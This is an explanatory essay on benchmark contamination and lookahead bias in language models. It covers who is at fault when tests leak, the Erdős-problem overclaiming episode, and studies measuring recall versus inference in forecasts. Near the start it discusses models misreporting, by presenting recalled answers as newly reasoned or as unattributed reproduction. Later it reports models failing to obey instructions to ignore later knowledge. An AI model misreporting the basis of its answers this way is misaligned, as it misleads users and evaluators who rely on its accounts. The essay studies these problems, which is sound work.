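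Someone is at fault only if a rule was broken. A developer who trains on a test whose terms forbid it is at fault. If a model searches for the answers after the tester has told it not to, the model is at fault, in the sense that its behaviour is what needs correcting. If a web crawl collected the questions by accident and no rule covered that, nobody is at fault.

The model is at fault for misreporting if it presents a remembered answer as newly worked out, and the developer is if the false account is in the company's announcement. Giving an answer without saying where it came from is not misreporting.

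Whoever overclaims is at fault. This is usually the developer, though it can be a journalist or a customer. The model may have done exactly what the tester asked.

Recalling that Canberra is the capital of Australia is legitimate on all three counts, because the question was about a fact and the model supplied it. Citing the answer as evidence of reasoning would be overclaiming.

Recalling an exam answer is more serious. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that was trained on about 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Nobody cheated, because the researchers were open about wanting to measure the effect of contamination. A company that published the 53.3% as a measure of reasoning ability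 would be overclaiming, and would also break a rule if the benchmarks' terms forbade training on them. If the contamination were accidental, the company would be at fault only once it knew, or if it should have checked. The model would be misreporting if it wrote out a derivation that played no part in its answer.

In a backtest, an investor tests a forecasting method on past events. Suppose a model recalls that a share price collapsed in 2020 and "predicts" the collapse from the 2019 accounts. The tester may have told the model to ignore everything after 2019, but such instructions may not work. GPT-4o recited nearly as many descriptions of bills with such an instruction as without one. When a model cannot follow a rule, the tester who relied on that rule is at fault. If the model attributes its forecast to the company's debts, it is misreporting the basis for the forecast. A fund that advertises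 the results as evidence of future returns is overclaiming, and its customers could lose money.

Using a recalled theorem is normally fine, since mathematicians build on one another's results, but it becomes a problem when nobody recognizes that the result was recalled. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives a cautionary example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory. After several wrong arguments, it produced a proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, and that his proof of the first half was exactly the one GPT-5 had produced. GPT-5's answers had not mentioned Alon, though GPT-5 Pro's answer named his paper when they asked again in a fresh session.

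The two mathematicians believe that GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without recognizing the source. If so, the proof was still correct and useful, no one had broken a rule, and the model had made no false statement about the proof's source. But if they had published it as an AI discovery, they would have been overclaiming in good faith. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) calls the risk "subconscious plagiarism".

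### Problems that were only listed as open

The best-known dispute of this kind was over how a result was described and had little to do with recall. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of Erdős problems, each marked as open or solved. In October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. Weil deleted the post.

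On Bloom's website, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution and found none. In his announcement, Weil took the label to mean that no mathematician had solved the problem.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney's account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* contradicts the second claim. They had told GPT-5 to search the internet for existing solutions, and it returned references they could check. Weil overclaimed, but by that account the model broke no rule and did not misreport its sources.

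The results were strong evidence that GPT-5 could search the mathematical literature. One solution it found was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem and proves something more general. Another was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

The same mistake happened again within months. As Quanta Magazine reports, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning that an AI model had solved problem 333 on its own. Another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In early January, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

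The community has since changed how it records such results. Mathematicians now post failed literature searches, which are some evidence that a problem is open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a public register with separate categories for AI solutions with no known precedent, AI solutions for which somebody later found comparable work, AI solutions that built on known work, and literature searches. The category of each entry therefore shows what is being claimed, as the fourth view requires.

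### Waiting for a claim

Most test scores are published without a claim about what they show. Under the fourth view, nobody can judge whether a model's knowledge was legitimate until someone states that claim. This is awkward for the people who run public rankings, since they have to publish scores before they know what readers will use them for.

Stating a claim is not enough either, because a developer can always choose a modest one. For example, "This model can answer the questions on this exam" is true of a model that memorized the answer key. The view works only if the claim is the one people rely on and the developer states it before seeing the score.

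Even an honest claim can be too vague to settle whether a model's prior knowledge counts as leakage. Suppose a developer says that a model "can solve problems like these". If the model trained on reworded test questions, it might pass ConStat's check with reworded questions but fail its check with new ones. Whether the model's score supports the claim depends on how much a problem can differ from the test questions and still count as "like these".

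People also reuse tests for purposes their makers never planned. Bloom started his list for his own use and thought perhaps nobody else would visit the website, but AI companies now treat it as a benchmark. Natural Questions paired each question with a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Roberts and colleagues, who used it as one of their three collections, removed the articles to test memory instead. They explained the change, so readers could judge the result, but a ranking copied into a sales presentation rarely comes with an explanation.

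*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on the same exam. The score alone can't show whether they are equally able. Developers nevertheless publish scores without arguing for what the scores show, and those scores already inform decisions about patients, defendants and job applicants. A defender of the fourth view would say that whoever makes such a decision must show that the score supports that use. But hospitals and courts rarely have access to the training data, and the developers who do may never have considered that use.

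## Whether recall and inference can be told apart in a model's answers

When a model correctly predicts a company's 2020 share price from its 2019 accounts, it may have inferred the price or recalled it. The date rule forbids using a recalled price, so a tester applying that rule has to know which happened. The counterfactual rule requires comparison with a model that never saw the price, but few testers can afford to train one, so most also have to look for signs of how the original model reached its answer.

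Recall and inference can produce the same words, so the answer alone doesn't show which one produced it. A model that has memorized how the dispute over the laboratory-origin claim developed can still write a sensible argument from the early evidence. The conformal test can show that a model has stored a text, but not that the stored text affected a particular answer. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) points out that whatever a model understands also came from its training data, which makes it hard to draw a formal line between understanding and memorization. It avoided the problem by giving GPT-4 forecasting questions whose answers nobody knew yet, but for questions about the past, testers need indirect evidence.

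### Asking with only a name and a date

One approach is to measure how strongly a model recalls an outcome when it has nothing to infer it from. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, used Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights and a training cutoff of December 2023. They gave it a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model had to answer from memory with "up", "down" or "unknown". From the probability that it gave each reply, they calculated its "lookahead propensity":

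LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model is confident that it knows what happened, and a value near 0 means it declines to say.

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date 29 July 2020, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

A confident reply can still be wrong, so Gao and colleagues compared P(up) − P(down) with what share prices did. This difference predicted returns only in the half of the cases with higher LAP. The confident replies therefore contained some real memory of outcomes.

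To find out whether that memory affected forecasts, the team showed the model 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. It rated each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. They then estimated

next-day return = φ · forecast + η · LAP + δ · (forecast × LAP) + company and date effects + error

A positive δ means that forecasts are more closely tied to returns where recall is stronger. The estimates were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ. A forecast one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1.

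They repeated the exercise with 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. This time the model predicted capital spending two quarters ahead, as a percentage of the company's assets.

| | Share returns | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Average LAP before the cutoff | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Effect of a forecast one unit higher, before the cutoff | 0.21 points | 0.55 points |
| Increase in that effect when LAP rises by one standard deviation | 0.067 points (32%) | 0.065 points (12%) |
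| Highest LAP after the cutoff | below 0.0001 | below 0.00001 |
| Effect of a forecast one unit higher, after the cutoff | 0.44 points | 0.23 points |

LAP fell sharply after the cutoff, which is good evidence that it measures exposure to outcomes in training. The model's forecasts still predicted both returns and spending, so it was not merely remembering. The link between recall and better forecasts was no longer statistically significant, and Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that memory had caused the link.

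That confirmation is weaker than it looks. After the cutoff, LAP was so close to zero that the regression had little variation from which to estimate an effect. In the capital-spending data, the tiny remaining differences between P(up) and P(down) predicted spending after the cutoff (t = 2.98), although the model could not have remembered that spending. For that period, the regression compared companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time, so the result may reflect lasting differences between companies.

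Volatile markets could also explain part of the result for share returns. Average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing. Good news may move shares further in such a market, so the same forecasts would be associated with larger returns even if the model recalled nothing. The proof behind the test assumes that the size of surprises does not depend on LAP.

A positive δ is still reasonable evidence that recall contributed to the forecasts as a group. But a δ of zero would not clear them. Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as

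forecast = honest forecast + γ · LAP · surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the model's tendency to use what it remembers. If V is the variance of the honest forecasts and S the variance of the surprises, outcomes rise with forecasts at the rate

slope = (V + γ · LAP · S) / (V + γ² · LAP² · S)

Suppose S is nine times V. If γ is 0.2, the slope rises from 1 when LAP is 0 to 2.06 when LAP is 1, and the test detects the difference. If γ is 1, the slope is 1 in both cases, because a forecast that copies the outcome matches it exactly. If LAP were always 0 or 1, the test would therefore miss a model that copied everything it remembered. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and claim only to detect whether γ is above zero, not to measure it.

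The test also cannot judge a single answer, because δ is an average over thousands of forecasts. The Kodak headline was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". Llama rated it good, explaining that the loan improved the company's prospects. A reader who did not know what happened the next day could easily have said the same. The high LAP shows that the model had stored the outcome, but not that it used it. A low LAP would not rule out recall, because a headline may trigger a memory that a name and a date do not.

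### Hiding the names

Another way to look for recall is to remove the cues that could trigger it. Lu and Setiawan asked the language model Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims from a fact-checking benchmark as true or false, without giving it any evidence. They then used software to replace names, places and dates with placeholders, and asked again.

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model recognized as true fell from 42% to 13%. The model also rejected more of the false claims, 94% instead of 85%, which offset most of the loss because 68% of the claims were false. Answering "false" every time would have scored 67.9%.

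Memory would explain this pattern. The model would recall which events happened when the names are present and default to "false" when they are masked. But masking also makes claims harder to judge by inference. One true claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The software replaced "Russia" with a placeholder for a place and mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the masked claim described a vaccine to fight a person. The model's confidence in the claim fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which is reasonable for that sentence regardless of what the model remembered.

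A company's name can matter for honest inference even when the masking works. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is more bad news for a retailer close to bankruptcy, but it may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements are identical.

The team measured this loss on earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so memory could not explain it. They asked the model how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut. Scores from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than scores from masked ones, and when a regression included both, the masked scores added nothing significant. An audit attributed about 41% of the loss to the model citing different evidence, and the rest to it interpreting the same passage differently.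 The gap between original and masked scores therefore does not by itself measure recall.

Wu and colleagues also found that keeping numbers, or the names of companies and executives, preserved more of the signal than keeping other details. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for simulated stock trading, similarly leaves returns and other figures unchanged and can hide company names and dates separately, so testers can see which of the two cues a model depends on. However, the text around a masked name can still identify the company, so masking may remove useful information without preventing recall.

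For this reason, a masking experiment needs a control model whose training data did not include the outcomes. Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. Masking raised the share of true claims that GPT-2-XL labelled true from 39% to 69%, the opposite of its effect on Qwen. They conclude that Qwen's drop was mostly due to recall.

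But GPT-2-XL is a poor control for Qwen because it was right only 61% of the time even with the names present. It may have been too weak to use the names for legitimate inference, in which case masking them would have made little difference. The effect of masking on confidence is better evidence of recall. Masking reduced Qwen's confidence in true claims by 28 percentage points and in false ones by only 9, while the two changes in GPT-2-XL were within 1 point of each other. A capable model without hindsight might also show a gap, because knowing who Kanye West is makes it easier to believe that he ran for president. The closest control would be an equally capable model with an earlier cutoff, or the same model tested on later claims, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

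Lu and Setiawan also measured how much the model gained from later documents, which is easier because the tester decides which documents to supply. On 2,513 claims, Qwen scored 0.753 with no evidence, 0.782 with evidence known to be no later than the claim, and 0.844 with all the evidence. Only part of the final 6.3-point gain is hindsight. Adding the rest of the evidence raised accuracy by 9.0 points for claims that had no evidence under the date limit, and by 3.1 points for claims that had some. Even the smaller gain is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the date limit also removed documents with no known date. On a second benchmark, where 91% of the evidence met the date limit, adding the rest produced almost no gain.

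### Four checks on exchange-rate forecasts

In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o 174,820 economic announcements from 1996 to 2024, such as inflation and employment figures. Each included the currency, the actual figure, the previous figure and economists' forecast, but not the date. The model predicted whether the news would strengthen or weaken the currency. A strategy of buying the two currencies with the best balance of news and selling the two with the worst had a Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by its volatility) above 0.7. Izadyar then ran four checks for hindsight.

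| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to guess the year of each announcement | On average, 5.7% of the guesses for a given year were right |
| Compare GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose cutoff was two years earlier | The gap between their ratings did not change significantly after GPT-3.5's cutoff |
| Ask for the correlation of inflation and unemployment with the next month's currency returns | The answers varied widely, and their averages missed the true values |
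| Ask which way each currency moved in each month, and trade on the replies | This "pure hindsight" portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, but the strategy's returns did not follow it |

The year-guessing check makes it unlikely that the model recognized individual announcements, since picking one of 29 years at random would be right 3.4% of the time. The comparison of the two models is less informative. Izadyar acknowledges that two years may be too short to reveal a small difference. The regression also compares only the average balance of positive and negative ratings, which hindsight could leave unchanged while making a model's forecasts more accurate.

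The hindsight portfolio is the most convincing check because it shows that the model had something to recall. The portfolio earned little before 2008 or after the training cutoff, and did best during the 2008 financial crisis, which the training data probably covered heavily. Yet the strategy tended to do slightly worse when the portfolio did well.

This check resembles Gao and colleagues' date-only query but gave the opposite result. The difference may come from the prompts, since Gao and colleagues' headline prompts named the company and gave the date, whereas Izadyar left out the date and the model could not guess it. A model can have memorized something and still not use it if the prompt does not trigger recall.

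Izadyar concludes that the forecasts reflect genuine reasoning, but the checks don't fully support that conclusion. The checks are good evidence against recall of particular months, but GPT-4o may also have read later research on what moved currencies in the 1990s. The date rule would forbid using that research in a forecast for 1998, while the counterfactual rule would generally allow it. Only the correlation check addresses this kind of knowledge. It covers just two economic variables, and a model might apply a pattern without being able to quantify it.

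### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity could, in principle, show whether it recalled or inferred an answer, even when the answer itself does not. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks that mainly require stored facts with ones that mainly require working something out. They found that some of the internal signals they tested were misleading. For example, the share of values close to zero in a model's early layers differed widely across 24 benchmarks. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, these differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. The signal had largely depended on how each prompt ended, and it did not differ significantly between the two kinds of benchmark.

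A probe gave clearer results. This simple classifier tries to predict the correct option from the model's internal state before the model starts its answer. In Qwen2.5, the probe beat always choosing the most common option by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a test of science facts, but by only 11 on MathQA, a test of mathematics. This suggests that the model often has a fact available before it writes anything, but works out a calculated answer later. The gap was smaller between a biomedical test, where the gain was 22 points, and a logic test, where it was 18. When Wang and colleagues averaged over three models and gave both kinds of benchmark the same prompt format, the probe still did better on the fact-based ones.

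Replacing the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer, sharply reduced every model's accuracy on SciQ. Adding it as an extra wrong option made little difference. The models may have relied on recognizing a familiar option instead of solving the problem. However, choosing "none of the above" is also harder because it requires rejecting every other option.

Wang and colleagues present these results as associations, not causes, and the results apply to kinds of benchmark rather than individual answers. Their categories also differ from the distinction a tester needs, because retrieving a fact about chemistry is a normal way to answer a chemistry question and does not show that the model had seen that question before.

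Lu and Setiawan tried to remove knowledge of outcomes from a model's internal state. They compressed Qwen3's state into a few numbers and trained a small classifier to judge claims from them. They measured how well those numbers predicted a description of what eventually happened, beyond what the evidence supported. Using one number instead of eight reduced the share of variation explained from about 17% to 3%, but the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives true and false claims equal weight) also fell, from 0.61 to 0.51. Nothing they tried removed the last 3%, because it was in the same information the classifier used to judge claims. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, since an account of what happened often reveals whether the claim was true.

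### When both routes lead to the answer

Tracing how a model produces an answer can show that both recall and inference contributed to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One path led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, another led directly from Dallas to Austin, and both made "Austin" more likely. These paths come from a "replacement model", described in *Circuit Tracing*, which substitutes more interpretable parts for some of the original ones, so they approximate what the original model does.

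Research on similar questions suggests that the balance between direct recall and step-by-step inference varies. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tested 45,595 prompts that required combining two facts. For up to 23% of the question types, it found strong evidence of a two-step path in more than 80% of cases, but according to the study, this path may not be the main influence on the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions.

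*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) recommends excluding questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because it associates her with that country, without working out the year. Excluding such questions makes a test cleaner, but does not show how the model answered the excluded questions.

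For some answers, the question of which route the model used may have no single answer. Suppose that on a set of past forecasts a model would be right 90% of the time by recall alone and 80% by inference alone. Suppose also that the two succeed independently, and that the model is right whenever either does. It will then be right 98% of the time:

- 18% because only recall succeeds (0.9 × 0.2)
- 8% because only inference succeeds (0.1 × 0.8)
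- 72% because both succeed (0.9 × 0.8)

In that 72% of cases, blocking either route would leave the answer unchanged. The Kodak forecast may be one of them, since the model recalled the rise and the headline gave good reason to expect one.

A tester can still ask whether the model would have been right without recall, which is the question behind the counterfactual rule. In this example, it would have been right 80% of the time. Someone who wants forecasts for next month needs that figure, because the model will have nothing to recall.

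## Whether knowledge can be withheld from a trained model

If testers could remove chosen facts from a model and leave everything else intact, they could set K by experiment rather than by argument. They could remove its knowledge of a share price, or of everything after 2019, then ask for the forecast again and compare the scores. Researchers have tried telling the model to ignore what it knows, altering its word probabilities as it answers, and training a new model on text without those facts.

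### Telling the model to forget

The easiest way to try to withhold knowledge from a trained model is to tell the model not to use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest, so the models had probably read the answers to the older questions but could not have read the answers to the newer ones. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

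The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the old and new questions. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for six ordinary models and 0.086 for three models trained to reason at length (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). The reasoning models were therefore worse at excluding prior knowledge from their forecasts, although they forecast the new questions well. When Li and colleagues prompted all the models to reason step by step before answering, the gaps were slightly larger, at 0.067 and 0.097.

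An automated check found no reference to later information in about 98% of the explanations, so the written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, explaining that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. The remaining gap was largest for politics (0.111) and smallest for business (0.010). Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

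Metaculus users found the two sets about equally hard. Their forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. But the gap in the model's scores could also come from how far ahead it had to forecast. The pretended cutoff was the same for every question, so a perfectly obedient model would have been forecasting less than a year and a half ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones. It would probably have done worse on the newer ones for that reason alone. The human scores don't rule this out, because the human forecasters had current news in both cases.

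Comparing two models on the same questions can show the effect of hindsight. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. Hindsight is the obvious reason for DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions.

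Instructing a model to forget something works better when the question asks about it directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place. It should answer 2020, because it is not supposed to know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Three models answered consistently with the pretended cutoff on 82.5% of questions about plain facts, but on just 19.2% of questions like this one, where the forgotten event matters only as a cause.

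Reasoning models did much better on these causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at least 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. Li and colleagues' result, which looks like the opposite, came from a different kind of task. A model that knows about the pandemic can still use the rule that the Games normally take place every four years to give the answer someone in 2018 would have given. It has no similar rule for working out what probability it would have put on an election result if it had not known who won.

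Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested Llama 3.3 on 900 historical events that it could date correctly. They told the model to pretend its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a plain instruction, and 89.5% of the time when the prompt also had it restate that cutoff in one sentence and then recall some relevant facts with their dates before answering. It still acknowledged about one event in ten, even though these were direct questions, which are the easier kind.

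### Adjusting the answer as the model writes it

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, change these scores without changing the large model's weights.

They start with two copies of a small model. They fine-tune one on the information to be forgotten (the "forget" model) and the other on similar information that the large model may keep (the "retain" model). When the large model answers a question, both small models read the same text and score the same tokens. The method then computes, for every token,

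adjusted score = large model's score + α · (retain model's score − forget model's score)

In terms of probabilities, this is

adjusted probability ∝ P · (q / p)^α

where P, q and p are the probabilities that the large, retain and forget models give to the token, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the small models agree about a token, its score doesn't change. If only the forget model favours it, the token becomes less likely.

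Suppose the question is which of three companies Broadcom might buy, and each name is a single token. The large model gives a probability of 0.6 to VMware, which Broadcom did buy, and 0.2 to each of the others. The forget model gives VMware 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, while the retain model gives VMware 0.05 and the others 0.475 each. With α = 1, VMware's weight is 0.6 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.06, and each of the others has 0.2 × 0.475/0.25 = 0.38. Dividing by the total of 0.82 gives VMware a probability of 7%. With α = 2, that probability falls to 0.4%.

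A second version of the method bans the k tokens that the forget model favours most strongly compared with the retain model.

Merchant and Levy tested both versions of the method on 41 large mergers that Google's Gemma 3 had memorized with 27 billion weights but mostly had not with 4 billion. They divided the mergers into two sets, used each in turn as the set to forget, and asked the model which companies a given buyer might consider acquiring the following year. Both versions of the method significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. General ability hardly suffered, with the model's MMLU score falling from 77.9% to 77.6% when the method adjusted token scores and to 75.1% when it banned 250 tokens at each step. Running two models with 4 billion weights alongside one with 27 billion adds about 30% to the computation for each token, which is tiny compared with the computation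 needed for retraining.

In another experiment, they asked Gemma to choose airline shares for a portfolio. The forget model had trained on reports of how Southwest and United performed in 2014–2016, and the retain model on reports from 2022–2024. The adjustment changed which airline Gemma preferred, so the method can affect a judgement as well as a name. However, it removed outdated knowledge, not hindsight.

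The method could in principle remove everything after a given date, if one small model trained on text from before that date and the other on text from after it. But in the merger experiment, Merchant and Levy removed only deals they had listed, using questions and answers about each one. The small models must also format their answers in the same way as the large one. If one small model predicts a ticker symbol after "1." and the other predicts a company name, the difference between their scores reflects the format, and the correction can become erratic.

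Choosing α is harder. A forecaster in Broadcom's industry might reasonably have given VMware a 10% chance without hindsight. In the example, α = 1 gives roughly that figure, while α = 2 leaves the model less informed than that forecaster. For a general benchmark of forgetting, Merchant and Levy chose the settings whose results came closest to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Someone testing a forecasting method has no such model to compare with, and would not need the adjustment if they had one.

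The forgotten fact also remains in the weights. A model that no longer names VMware may still favour companies that benefited from the merger, much as models that were supposed to have no knowledge of the pandemic still gave 2021 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics.

### Training on dated text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date avoids these difficulties if the texts are dated correctly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces such models for Polish from before 1918. It traces the approach through TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, a yearly series from 1999 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of the recent yearly series, with models of up to 4 billion weights and cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

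In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of web text collected by its cutoff. Text can be collected long after it was written but never before, so this method keeps out text written after the cutoff.

Teaching the models to follow instructions could have let later knowledge back in, since people or current models write most of the examples used for this. Yan and colleagues therefore had a current model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words, and a script discarded any example that used other words. To check the cutoffs, they measured how well the models predicted company news from each quarter. For the 2020 model, news became steadily harder to predict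 after 2020, and the models for other years showed the same pattern.

The main experiment used 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. A model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price, on the same scale as in Gao and colleagues' test. In the dated condition, the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, so the 2018 model rated the 2019 headlines. In the other condition, the 2024 model rated all of them. Yan and colleagues did the same with Kelly and colleagues' models and with ChronoGPT. The table shows how many percentage points the next day's return rose when the rating was one standard deviation higher, and the annual Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that bought the "good" shares and sold the "bad" ones short.

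| Model | Return effect, dated | Return effect, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, dated | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.33 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| The same model, instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

Most of DatedGPT's success evidently did not depend on later knowledge. To measure what later knowledge added, Yan and colleagues estimated

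next-day return = β₁ · dated rating + β₂ · (2024 rating − dated rating) + company and date effects + error

For DatedGPT, β₂ was 0.47. When the dated model rated a headline neutral and the 2024 model rated it good, the next day's return was on average 0.47 percentage points higher than when both rated it neutral. A disagreement of one standard deviation was associated with a difference of 0.264 points (t = 10.65), which Yan and colleagues call the lookahead premium.

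This figure probably overstates the value of hindsight. Rearranging the equation shows that β₂ is the weight that the 2024 model's rating gets when the regression also includes the dated one:

(β₁ − β₂) · dated rating + β₂ · 2024 rating

Combining two forecasts usually improves accuracy even when neither forecaster has seen the outcome, because their errors partly cancel. Two models that both predated the headlines could therefore also produce a positive β₂. A fair control would be to run the same regression on such a pair and subtract the resulting β₂.

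The simple comparison in the table doesn't have this problem, but the 2024 model may also be better at reading headlines. DatedGPT's average score on general benchmarks rose from 39.4% for the 2013 model to 41.8% for the 2024 model. Yan and colleagues think better training data is an unlikely explanation, partly because Kelly and colleagues' dated models performed steadily after 2014.

Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage when they used their own models differently. They averaged the models' numerical representations of news articles by company and month, then used past returns to learn how to trade on them. For 2014 to May 2020, portfolios based on the dated models did about as well as those based on the final model, or better. They suggest that later text changes these representations without making them more useful for predicting returns. Asking a model whether a headline is good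 for a named company seems more likely to draw on what it remembers about that company. So a test that finds no sign of hindsight in one use of a model doesn't show that another use is free of it.

### A model from 1930

Much older cutoffs leave out far more. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its "modern twin" has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on recent web text.

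Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. The knowledge gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, so about half of it came from questions about things the model had no chance to learn.

The other half is harder to explain because the twins differ in more than the dates of their training text. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page came from a scan. In a controlled experiment using the same amount of computation, models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The developers also caution in the talkie-lm software notes that the two collections cover different subjects.

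Unfamiliar language may matter too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an everyday scene continues. Removing questions on modern topics left its score at 36%. But after a current model rewrote some of the remaining questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The change of style cut the gap between them from 30 points to 14 but barely affected Talkie's score.

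Both versions of talkie learned facts from after their cutoff date. An early version with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The full version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the collection for anachronistic phrases, but such a filter can miss misdated documents and modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They also found that newer AI-based scanning systems tend to insert modern facts into the transcriptions.

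Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. For journals and other series, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s may carry a date from before 1913.

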